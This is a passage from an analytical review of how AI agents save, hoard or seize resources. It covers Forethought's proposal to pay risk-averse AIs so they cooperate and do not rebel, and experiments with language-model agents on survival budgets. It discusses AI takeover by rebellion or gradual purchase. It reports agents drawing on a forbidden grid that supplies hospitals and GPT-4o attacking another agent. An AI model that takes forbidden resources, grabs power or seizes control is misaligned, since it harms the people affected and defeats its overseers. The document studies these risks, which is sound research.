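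Utility can never exceed 1, so rebelling is worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. Cooperating for a payment of x dollars is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)). This exceeds 0.5 when x is above 100 × ln 51, so an offer of about $394 is enough. If the AI discounts at 10 percent a year, that equals about 10 cents a day spread over time.

The offer depends heavily on how the chance of payment compares with the chance of a successful rebellion. The table keeps the first at 51 percent and varies the second, using the same formula.

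| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Payment needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | $22 |
| 40% | $153 |
| 50% | $394 |
| 50.9% | $623 |
| 51% or more | No payment is enough if the prize is unlimited |

Forethought accepts that the scheme fails for an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. It hopes that people can first make deals with weaker AIs and use those AIs' work to align the stronger ones. Salamon described the same limit, writing that trade is possible only while the chance of escape is smaller than the chance of reward.

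The risk aversion must not be too strong either. An extremely cautious AI might steal $10 with a 99 percent chance of success instead of cooperating for a 51 percent chance of $394. Given this choice, an AI with α at 0.01 would cooperate, but one with α above about 0.07 would steal. A much less cautious AI, with α at 0.000001, would also cooperate, but for about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that even this could be affordable, since a day's work by a superintelligent system would be worth far more.

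### Replies to four worries

One worry is that AIs would save their payments and gradually gain control. Forethought replies that payments on this scale would add little to the power of AIs that already ran companies and advised governments. It compares the payments to expensive wine that a dictator gives his generals, which hardly helps them stage a coup but may make them less inclined to. It adds that people would monitor the AIs, and that risk-averse AIs would be too reluctant to hold risky assets to grow their wealth much.

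Another worry is that the proposal trains AIs to care about resources at all. Forethought agrees that AIs with no such interest might be safer, but doubts that developers can produce them, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to acquire resources and training often rewards doing so. It therefore proposes to shape the drive. This is a reasonable reply to the objection that the proposal creates a new motive, but the AI would still always prefer more resources to less.

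A risk-averse AI might also seize control to prevent a catastrophe. Forethought imagines an AI that wants blue paperclips and dreads red ones, and that can turn each dollar into one more blue paperclip. There is a 20 percent chance that a catastrophe will create 2,000 red paperclips. A successful takeover would prevent this, so a rebellion with a 50 percent chance of success would cut the risk to 10 percent.

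The AI still cooperates, because the payment would make the catastrophe much less bad. If it cooperates, it has a 9.8 percent chance of facing the catastrophe with nothing and a 10.2 percent chance of facing it with 394 blue paperclips. With this utility function, having those paperclips makes the catastrophe only about a fiftieth as bad. The combined risk is equivalent to slightly less than a 10 percent chance of the full catastrophe, which is just better than rebelling. Doubling the payment brings that equivalent chance close to 9.8 percent.

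The payment in this example serves as the AI's reserve, so it must still be available after the catastrophe. If the same disaster bankrupted the developer or froze the AI's account, the payment would not reduce the AI's loss. If the AI expected to have the money in only 40 percent of catastrophes, cooperating would be equivalent to about a 12 percent chance of the full catastrophe, and the AI would rebel. Forethought also warns against combining CARA with the goal of maximising human welfare, because such an AI might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out an even worse future.

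The remaining worry is that an AI might seek control to make the future more predictable. Even a small purchase can change which people meet and which children are born, which can change the number of paperclips centuries later. An AI in control of the world would be less exposed to such accidents. Forethought calculates that this barely raises the payment needed to make the AI cooperate. In an example where a successful takeover yields 1,000 paperclips, the payment rises from 392.95 paperclips' worth to at most 393.18, however unpredictable the future is. The future is also unpredictable after a failed rebellion, so unpredictability makes both rebelling and cooperating less attractive.

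### What a CARA agent would do with its pay

The replies about catastrophe and variance concern a choice between cooperating and rebelling. The worry about saving is different, and the theory of precautionary saving is less reassuring about it. A CARA agent's precautionary saving does not fall as the agent gets richer. In the two-period model, it equals ασ²/4 for a normally distributed risk with standard deviation σ. The table applies this formula to the two levels of risk aversion that Forethought considers.

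| Standard deviation of the risk | Extra saving, α = 0.01 | Extra saving, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 6 cents | Almost nothing |
| $400 | $400 | 4 cents |
| $10,000 | $250,000 | $25 |
| $4 million | $40 billion | $4 million |

With α at 0.01, the AI saves very little against small risks and an enormous amount against large ones. The dividing line is a risk with a standard deviation of $400, for which the extra saving is also $400. If the standard deviation is $10,000, the AI would save an extra $250,000, or 25 times the standard deviation, which is hoarding by any ordinary measure. An AI that had less than that and could not borrow would save everything it had.

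The risk in Forethought's main example is relatively harmless. An exact calculation shows that an AI with a 51 percent chance of receiving $394 tomorrow, and otherwise nothing, would save about $66 as a precaution. The risks would be much larger if AIs ran businesses on their own account or if people paid them much more.

Forethought recommends paying AIs tens, hundreds or thousands of times the minimum, partly as a margin for error and partly because they may deserve it. The effect on saving depends on whether the risk to their pay grows with it. The next table uses Caballero's many-period model with α at 0.01. The AI discounts the future at 10 percent a year and earns 4 percent on its savings, and lasting shocks to its pay have a standard deviation of about an eighth of that pay.

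| Yearly pay | Standard deviation of yearly shocks | Amount the AI wants to save each year |
|---|---|---|
| $40 (about 11 cents a day) | $5 | None (it would borrow $137) |
| $400 | $50 | $172 |
| $4,000 | $500 | $31,100 |

At the lowest pay, impatience outweighs precaution and the AI spends whatever it can. At ten times the pay, it saves more than 40% of its income and has no target at which it would stop. At a hundred times the pay, it wants to save far more than it earns, so at first it would spend nothing. Precaution grows with the square of the risk, while the effect of impatience stays the same in dollars. If the AI earned $4,000 a year but the shocks stayed at $5 instead of growing with its pay, it still wouldn't want to save. Steady pay therefore matters more than low pay for a developer worried about hoarding.

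These calculations assume that the AI, like a household, gets separate utility from what it spends in each period. Forethought's formula instead calculates utility once, from the AI's total wealth. If the AI turns that wealth into paperclips and cares only about how many it makes in total, it gains nothing by spreading production evenly over time. It then has no precautionary reason to save, because moving a dollar from this year to the next does not reduce the risk to the total.

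Another reason for such an AI to save is that its savings may grow faster than it discounts later paperclips. If it discounts them at 10 percent a year, it should spend everything at once when its savings earn a safe 4 percent, but at 12 percent it should wait for as long as the savings stay secure. An AI that does not discount would wait at any positive safe return. Whether the two-period rule applies therefore depends on the goal. An AI that wants to run an experiment every month needs money every month, while one that wants paperclips to exist someday can wait.

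Saving would also weaken one of the proposal's main benefits. Forethought hopes that misaligned AIs will reveal their goals by spending their payments on what they value. An AI that saves its pay reveals little, because saving is useful for many different goals. Developers could pay in computing time that expires after a month, but the AI would then have no reserve and would depend entirely on further payments. Expiring payments would also be less useful to it, and Forethought wants payments to be flexible enough to serve almost any goal.

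### Refusing a gamble and refusing a safe gain

Forethought is right that a CARA agent would avoid risky investments. If shares earned 5 percentage points more than cash on average, with a volatility of 20 percent, an AI with α at 0.01 would put about $125 into them, whether it owned $1,000 or $1 billion, and keep the rest in cash or other safe assets. It would also be unwilling to stake its income on an attempt to seize power. If it was certain of receiving $394 for cooperating, it would rebel only if it thought the chance of failure was below about 2 percent. If it was certain of receiving $1,000, that chance would have to be below about one in 22,000.

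The AI's utility rises, if only slightly, with every extra dollar, so neither calculation gives it a reason to turn down a risk-free gain. Forethought argues that developers could train AIs to work as hard for another dollar when they have $1,000 as when they have $10. This would make the AIs more useful, but they would lack one reason rich people stop accumulating, which is that they would rather rest.

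A single AI on the minimum wage would accumulate money slowly through safe saving. If it saved 10 cents a day at 4 percent interest, it would have a little under $50,000 after a century. But Forethought recommends paying every running instance of a model separately, in case instances do not care about each other's income. If a million instances did share a goal and pooled their pay, they would receive about $40 million a year, or about $4 billion at a hundred times the minimum wage, without making any risky investments.

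Wealth of this kind would not make a CARA agent bolder at given odds. Savings it would keep whatever happened cancel out of the comparison between rebelling and cooperating, and savings it would lose by failing make it more careful. But savings can change the odds. Suppose an AI has a 40 percent chance of a successful rebellion and accepts $153 to cooperate. If it then uses its savings to buy computing power that raises the chance to 52 percent, no payment with a 51 percent chance of arriving will be enough. A more reliable promise would help, because with a 99 percent chance of payment, some offer would be enough unless the AI was at least 99 percent sure of winning.

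An AI could also gain control without rebelling. It might buy the computers it runs on, then a share in the company that supplies their electricity, and then the land around the power station. If each purchase were legal and made its position more secure, risk aversion would give it no reason to refuse and might even motivate the purchase. A limit would have to come from something else, such as a cap on what AIs may own, a review of their purchases, or a goal that gave them better uses for the money.

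## AI agents whose work ends when a budget runs out: a model and experiments

An agent can act as if it feared ruin even when its objective includes no risk aversion. In the model of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, an AI agent maximises its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Each reward, positive or negative, also changes the agent's budget by the same amount, and the agent stops for good if the budget reaches zero.

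### Losing the future and escaping the loss

This rule pulls the agent in two directions. Ruin costs it all the reward it could have earned later, which makes it cautious. But it can never lose more than its budget, which makes it bold. If an agent with a budget of 10 causes a loss of 100, it loses only 10 itself. With a budget of b in round t, its expected total reward is

vₜ(b) = E[max(X, −b)] + E[vₜ₊₁(b + X), counted only if b + X is above zero]

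where X is the reward from this round's choice. The first term cuts off losses at the size of the budget, and the second leaves out all future reward if the agent is ruined.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the example of an AI assistant whose budget is the patience of the person it is helping. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme, deeply detailed one.

| Choice | Possible rewards | True average | Average at a budget of 10 | Chance of ruin at a budget of 10 |
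|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 | 10% |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 | 5% |

With one round left and a budget of 10, the assistant gives the extreme answer, because its expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. If its budget were above 50, it would give the moderate answer, because it would have too much to lose.

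An assistant with a budget of 10 and a long conversation ahead does better to ask for more detail. Two extreme answers would probably raise its budget to 30, but with an almost 10 percent risk of ruin. Asking 11 times would safely raise the budget to 21, enough to survive a moderate answer that goes wrong. This gives up about 66, since each of those rounds earns 1 instead of the moderate answer's average of 7. If 100 rounds remain and each is worth about 7, a 10 percent risk of ruin means an average loss of about 70, so asking is slightly better. This rough estimate fits the solutions that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the agent stops choosing the risky answer at a horizon between 100 and 200 rounds.

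The paper's theorems give conditions for three kinds of behaviour. An agent with a low budget and a long horizon picks the option most likely to keep it going. An agent with a low budget near the end picks the option with the best possible gains and ignores the losses. An agent with a large enough budget picks the option with the highest average reward. A budget that could absorb the worst possible loss in every remaining round is always large enough. One sentence in the paper links large budgets to caution, but the proof contradicts it, and the paper's discussion links caution to low budgets.

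Dutta and Radner's profit-maximising firm also plays safe when it is close to failing and takes more risk as it gets richer. But it has no final round, so it never reaches a point where it has little future left to protect.

### Why this model cannot show hoarding

Reward and budget are the same quantity in this model, so an assistant with a large budget has satisfied the person many times. It cannot add to its budget any other way, so the model cannot show an agent taking resources against the wishes of the person or company it works for. The agent also cannot spend its budget on anything, so it never has to decide when it has enough.

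The threat of ruin can even slow accumulation. A cautious assistant with a budget of 10 asks for more detail and gains 1, although the extreme answer would have added 9 on average. With a high budget it gains about 7 a round, but it would do the same even if it could never be ruined.

The model does show a different conflict of interest. If the person bears the whole loss from a bad answer, the extreme answer is worth only 4.5 to them but 9 to the assistant. A harsher penalty for a disastrous answer has no effect, because the assistant already loses everything it has. A bonus for satisfying the person would not help either, since the extreme answer satisfies them slightly more often than the moderate one. A large enough bonus for the neutral outcome would work, because only asking for more detail leads to it. A bigger budget would also work. With one round left, raising it from 10 to 60 makes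 the assistant choose the answer that is best for the person, so a reserve can make an agent safer to employ.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave five language models a simpler version of the problem. A player starts with $1 and picks one of two coins each round. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, and the game ends if the player runs out of money. With three rounds, starting with gold leaves the player with about $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for starting with silver. With ten rounds, starting with silver is better.

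Three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one, as the theory predicts. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, chose silver both times. The reasoning models also chose silver in the short game when asked for a quick answer. These were single trials, which Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer only as an illustration. The models were also told to maximise their expected returns, so the trials tested whether they could work out the best choice, not whether they feared ruin. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answer in the long game came from a faulty calculation, which counted the full $10 loss in the final round although a player with $1 can lose only $1.

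### A shared reserve that ran dry

In longer experiments, agents can build up reserves or run them down. An agent that saves may be prudent, but it may also be imitating what people write about saving, or following its prompt. An agent that saves too little may simply be short-sighted.

In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) put four copies of a language model in charge of four simulated electricity users who share an energy reserve. Each user produces 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day and needs 10 at night, so together they are 11 kWh short every night. The reserve refills fastest when it is half full. The researchers prompted each agent to maintain its own operational continuity, and warned that draining the reserve would reduce its future capacity for everyone. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 each played in separate groups for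 24 rounds, without knowing how long the run would last.

All three models preserved the reserve when it could refill by at least 11 kWh a day. In a scarcer version, it could refill by at most 9.17 kWh a day. The agents could have closed the gap if each had switched off about half a kWh of the 3 kWh of optional demand, but they effectively emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs. They then had to buy expensive power from the grid, and at least 93 percent of those purchases came in the second half of the run.

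Each agent also had a private battery. The paper gives no figures for how much the agents stored in it, but the rules let them save little. The battery held 10 kWh, and agents had to use it before they could draw on the shared reserve. Even an agent that switched off all its optional demand needed 7 kWh a night, so it could carry over at most 3 kWh. Agents could not stockpile shared energy, because no request could exceed that night's unmet demand. They were also prompted to keep useful charge in their batteries, so an agent with a full battery could have been following that instruction rather than saving as a precaution.

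The experiment therefore cannot show hoarding, but it may show short-sightedness. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what self-interested users would do if they discounted the future. Users who value the next round's service at 95 percent of this round's would preserve the reserve, while those who value it at 90 percent would drain the reserve about as much as the language models did.

An agent would also apply a discount of 10 percent if it thought that each round had a one-in-ten chance of being the last, and so expected about ten rounds in total. The models may therefore have guessed that the run would be short, which would make using up the reserve quite reasonable. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues add that poor planning, a failure to coordinate or a poor understanding of how the reserve refills could have had the same effect. More reasoning effort clearly helped only Gemini, whose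 average reserve rose from 46 percent below the half-full level to 10 percent below it.

Agents may also hold too little because they misjudge what they will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, how much more of their budget they would need to finish a task. The tasks were solving puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and running a simulated warehouse. On every task, every model underestimated more often than it overestimated. On attempts that eventually failed, the models predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. An agent with this bias could hold too small a reserve even if it was very prudent, like an insurer that expects too few claims.

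### Agents that kept taking more

In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), thinking uses up an agent's survival budget. Agents use energy for every token (a word or part of a word) they generate, and gain 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly. An agent shuts down when its energy reaches zero, but a donation from another agent can revive it. Five small open models took part in runs of 30 rounds.

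When the prompt told each agent to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models survived every round. They tried to earn more in at least 99 percent of their rounds, and earned between 1.13 and 1.42 units for each unit they spent. The two larger models used more energy per round and lasted only 14 and 5 rounds on average.

In another version, the energy used per token did not depend on the size of the model, and no agent ran out of energy. Qwen3.5-4B gained about 2.8 units of energy for each unit it used, so over 30 rounds it saved enough for roughly 50 more. It still attempted a question in 99 percent of its rounds, and a wrong answer lost it only the energy for the tokens used to produce it. The agents had been told to maximise their energy and had nothing else to use it for, which may explain this apparent hoarding.

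When Hansen and colleagues instead told the agents to maximise the group's total energy, Gemma4-E4B gave energy away in 29 percent of its actions. Almost all donations in the group went to the two larger models. Gemma ran out of energy in 40 percent of runs, though it had never done so when working for itself. An agent that mainly feared ruin would not have given away its reserve like this.

The agents also took about the same risks whether or not they were in danger of shutting down. When they worked for themselves, hard questions made up 38.1 percent of their attempts at normal token prices and 38.0 percent at the lower prices. This comparison is imperfect because the larger models shut down early at normal prices and made fewer attempts. Memory had a much bigger effect than prices, since agents without any record of earlier rounds chose hard questions 56.6 percent of the time. Their caution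 therefore probably came from seeing which questions they got wrong.

In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested more directly whether agents take resources they do not need. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or take 10 units at a time from a power grid. The prompt forbids using the grid because it supplies hospitals and homes. In two of the three versions, the agents start with enough power to survive without taking more.

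Some of the 11 models hardly ever used the grid. Others used it up to 36 times in a simulation, even when power was abundant. That many uses would bring in 360 units, while four agents need only 52 to survive all 13 turns. Survival is the only goal and the simulation then ends, so prudence cannot explain taking so much. The models may have overreacted to a prompt about survival, or imitated the desperate characters in survival stories. Nearly half of the models used the grid substantially more often when power was scarce, so need played some part.

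### Models trained on human savers

In *S²-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on real households' survey answers about their finances. They then let the models manage the budgets of 1,060 simulated Chinese households, based on real ones, for the last four months of 2018. Each month a model chose what share of a household's available money to spend. Income was certain and cash earned no interest. The table compares three of the models with the plan that Li and colleagues calculated to be the best balance of spending and saving.

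| Who decided | Average spending over four months (yuan) | Cash in December, compared with the calculated plan (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated plan | 43,235 | – |
| YN-master-9B | 30,141 | 13,094 more |
| YN-Lite-4B | 40,939 | 2,296 more |
| YN-mini | 66,436 | 23,201 less |

YN-master-9B faced no income risk, so its extra cash cannot be a response to it. The model did not accurately imitate human savers either. Combined with the households' earlier spending, its choices implied yearly spending 19.7 percent below what the real households spent. All three models were trained on the same survey answers from human savers, but one saved far too much and another far too little, so the training did not give them a consistent approach to saving.

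YN-master-9B also reacted oddly to a tax cut, spending 904 yuan less when the cut gave the average household 221 yuan more over the period. None of the theories of saving covered earlier predicts that a guaranteed increase in income will reduce spending. When Li and colleagues showed the model the calculated plan's recommendation each month, its spending rose to 43,478 yuan, almost exactly what the plan recommended. The model therefore probably did not have a strong preference for a large reserve.

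### Agents that seemed to have enough

The best evidence for a stopping point comes from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). Masumori and Ikegami put language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures gathering food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gains 50 when it finds an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also use 150 units to create another agent, as long as there are fewer than 60 agents. The prompt includes these rules but no goal, not even to survive.

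Once energy was plentiful and the population had reached its limit, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled in the areas with the most energy, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring the whole grid although they had enough. An agent that stays still collects nothing, so GPT-4.1-mini behaved as if it had a modest buffer. GPT-4o's behaviour is harder to interpret because exploring uses energy as well as finding it, and Masumori and Ikegami's maps show where the agents went but not how much energy they held.

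An agent can also stay still for reasons other than having enough energy. In one published example, an agent had 343 units of energy and could see ten energy sources. It could have used 4 units to reach the nearest one and gained 50. Instead, it stayed where it was and wrote that it was "prioritizing systematic energy accumulation". Its notes from the three previous steps used almost the same phrases, so it may have fallen into a repetitive pattern.

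In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents created another agent when they had little more than the required 150 units, which left them with almost no reserve. A minority saved much more first, although all the agents had the same instructions. Energy was abundant and few agents died, so even a very small reserve was usually enough.

The wording of the prompt could affect an agent's behavior more than danger did. Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 percent of trials, but in only 17 percent when the prompt also described it as a player in a simulation game. They interpret this drop as a sign that the attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. The drop is explained at least as well by the model continuing whatever kind of story the prompt suggests. The percentages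 in this experiment are all multiples of one-sixth, so each may come from as few as six trials.

Agents also sometimes followed an instruction at the risk of dying. In another test, they were told in the prompt to fetch a treasure and warned that reaching it meant crossing deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in every trial, while GPT-4o did so in only a third.

### How to tell the explanations apart

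None of these experiments varies only the risk to an agent's income. Li and colleagues come closest with a version in which income is uncertain, but that version also changes the prices, the interest rate and the set of spending choices. They tested it only with the calculated plan and with models that received the plan's advice.

A better experiment would give an agent an average of 100 units per round and deduct 60 to keep it running. The agent could spend the rest on its task or save it. Researchers would tell the agent to do as much work as possible, not to build up its balance, so that saving would leave less for its goal in that round. They would compare a certain income of 100 with an even chance of 75 or 125, and with an even chance of 50 or 150. They would also tell the agent that each round had a 1 percent chance of being the last. This would avoid a gamble in a known final round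 and make the agent slightly impatient, so buffer-stock theory would predict a target balance.

A prudent agent would save more as its income became riskier. In the two-period example with log utility, the extra saving is about 3.0 for incomes of 75 or 125 and 11.2 for incomes of 50 or 150. An agent that feared only ruin would need no reserve in the first two conditions, because even an income of 75 covers the charge of 60. In the third, a bad round pays 50 and would leave the agent 10 short. A reserve of 100 would cover ten bad rounds in a row, and the chance that any given ten rounds are all bad is about one in 1,000. An agent that kept adding to a reserve of 5,000 would be hoarding.

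Some agents should start with a reserve of 5,000. Otherwise an agent moving slowly towards a distant target, like the worker whose target was 433 years' pay, would look the same as one that never stops accumulating. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Explanation | Reserve when income becomes riskier | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Prudence with a target | Rises, then levels off | The agent spends down a reserve of 5,000 |
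| Hoarding from fear of ruin | Keeps growing whenever ruin is possible | The agent adds to a reserve of 5,000 |
| Following instructions | Changes little | The reserve grows if the prompt asks for a high balance |
| Imitating human savers | May rise, or stay near a familiar rule such as three months' expenses | The reserve changes if the prompt describes a household instead of an abstract game |
| Short-sightedness | Stays close to zero | The reserve stays small even if the prompt promises a much longer run |

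People also save more when their income is uncertain, so an agent could pass the main test just by imitating them. The researchers would need to repeat the test with the same numbers in different settings, such as a household, a company and a game with meaningless tokens. A prudent agent should hold about the same reserve in all of them. The researchers should also ask each agent how long it expects its reserve to last. An agent that holds a small reserve but expects it to last for many bad rounds may be as cautious as any other but wrong about how much it needs.
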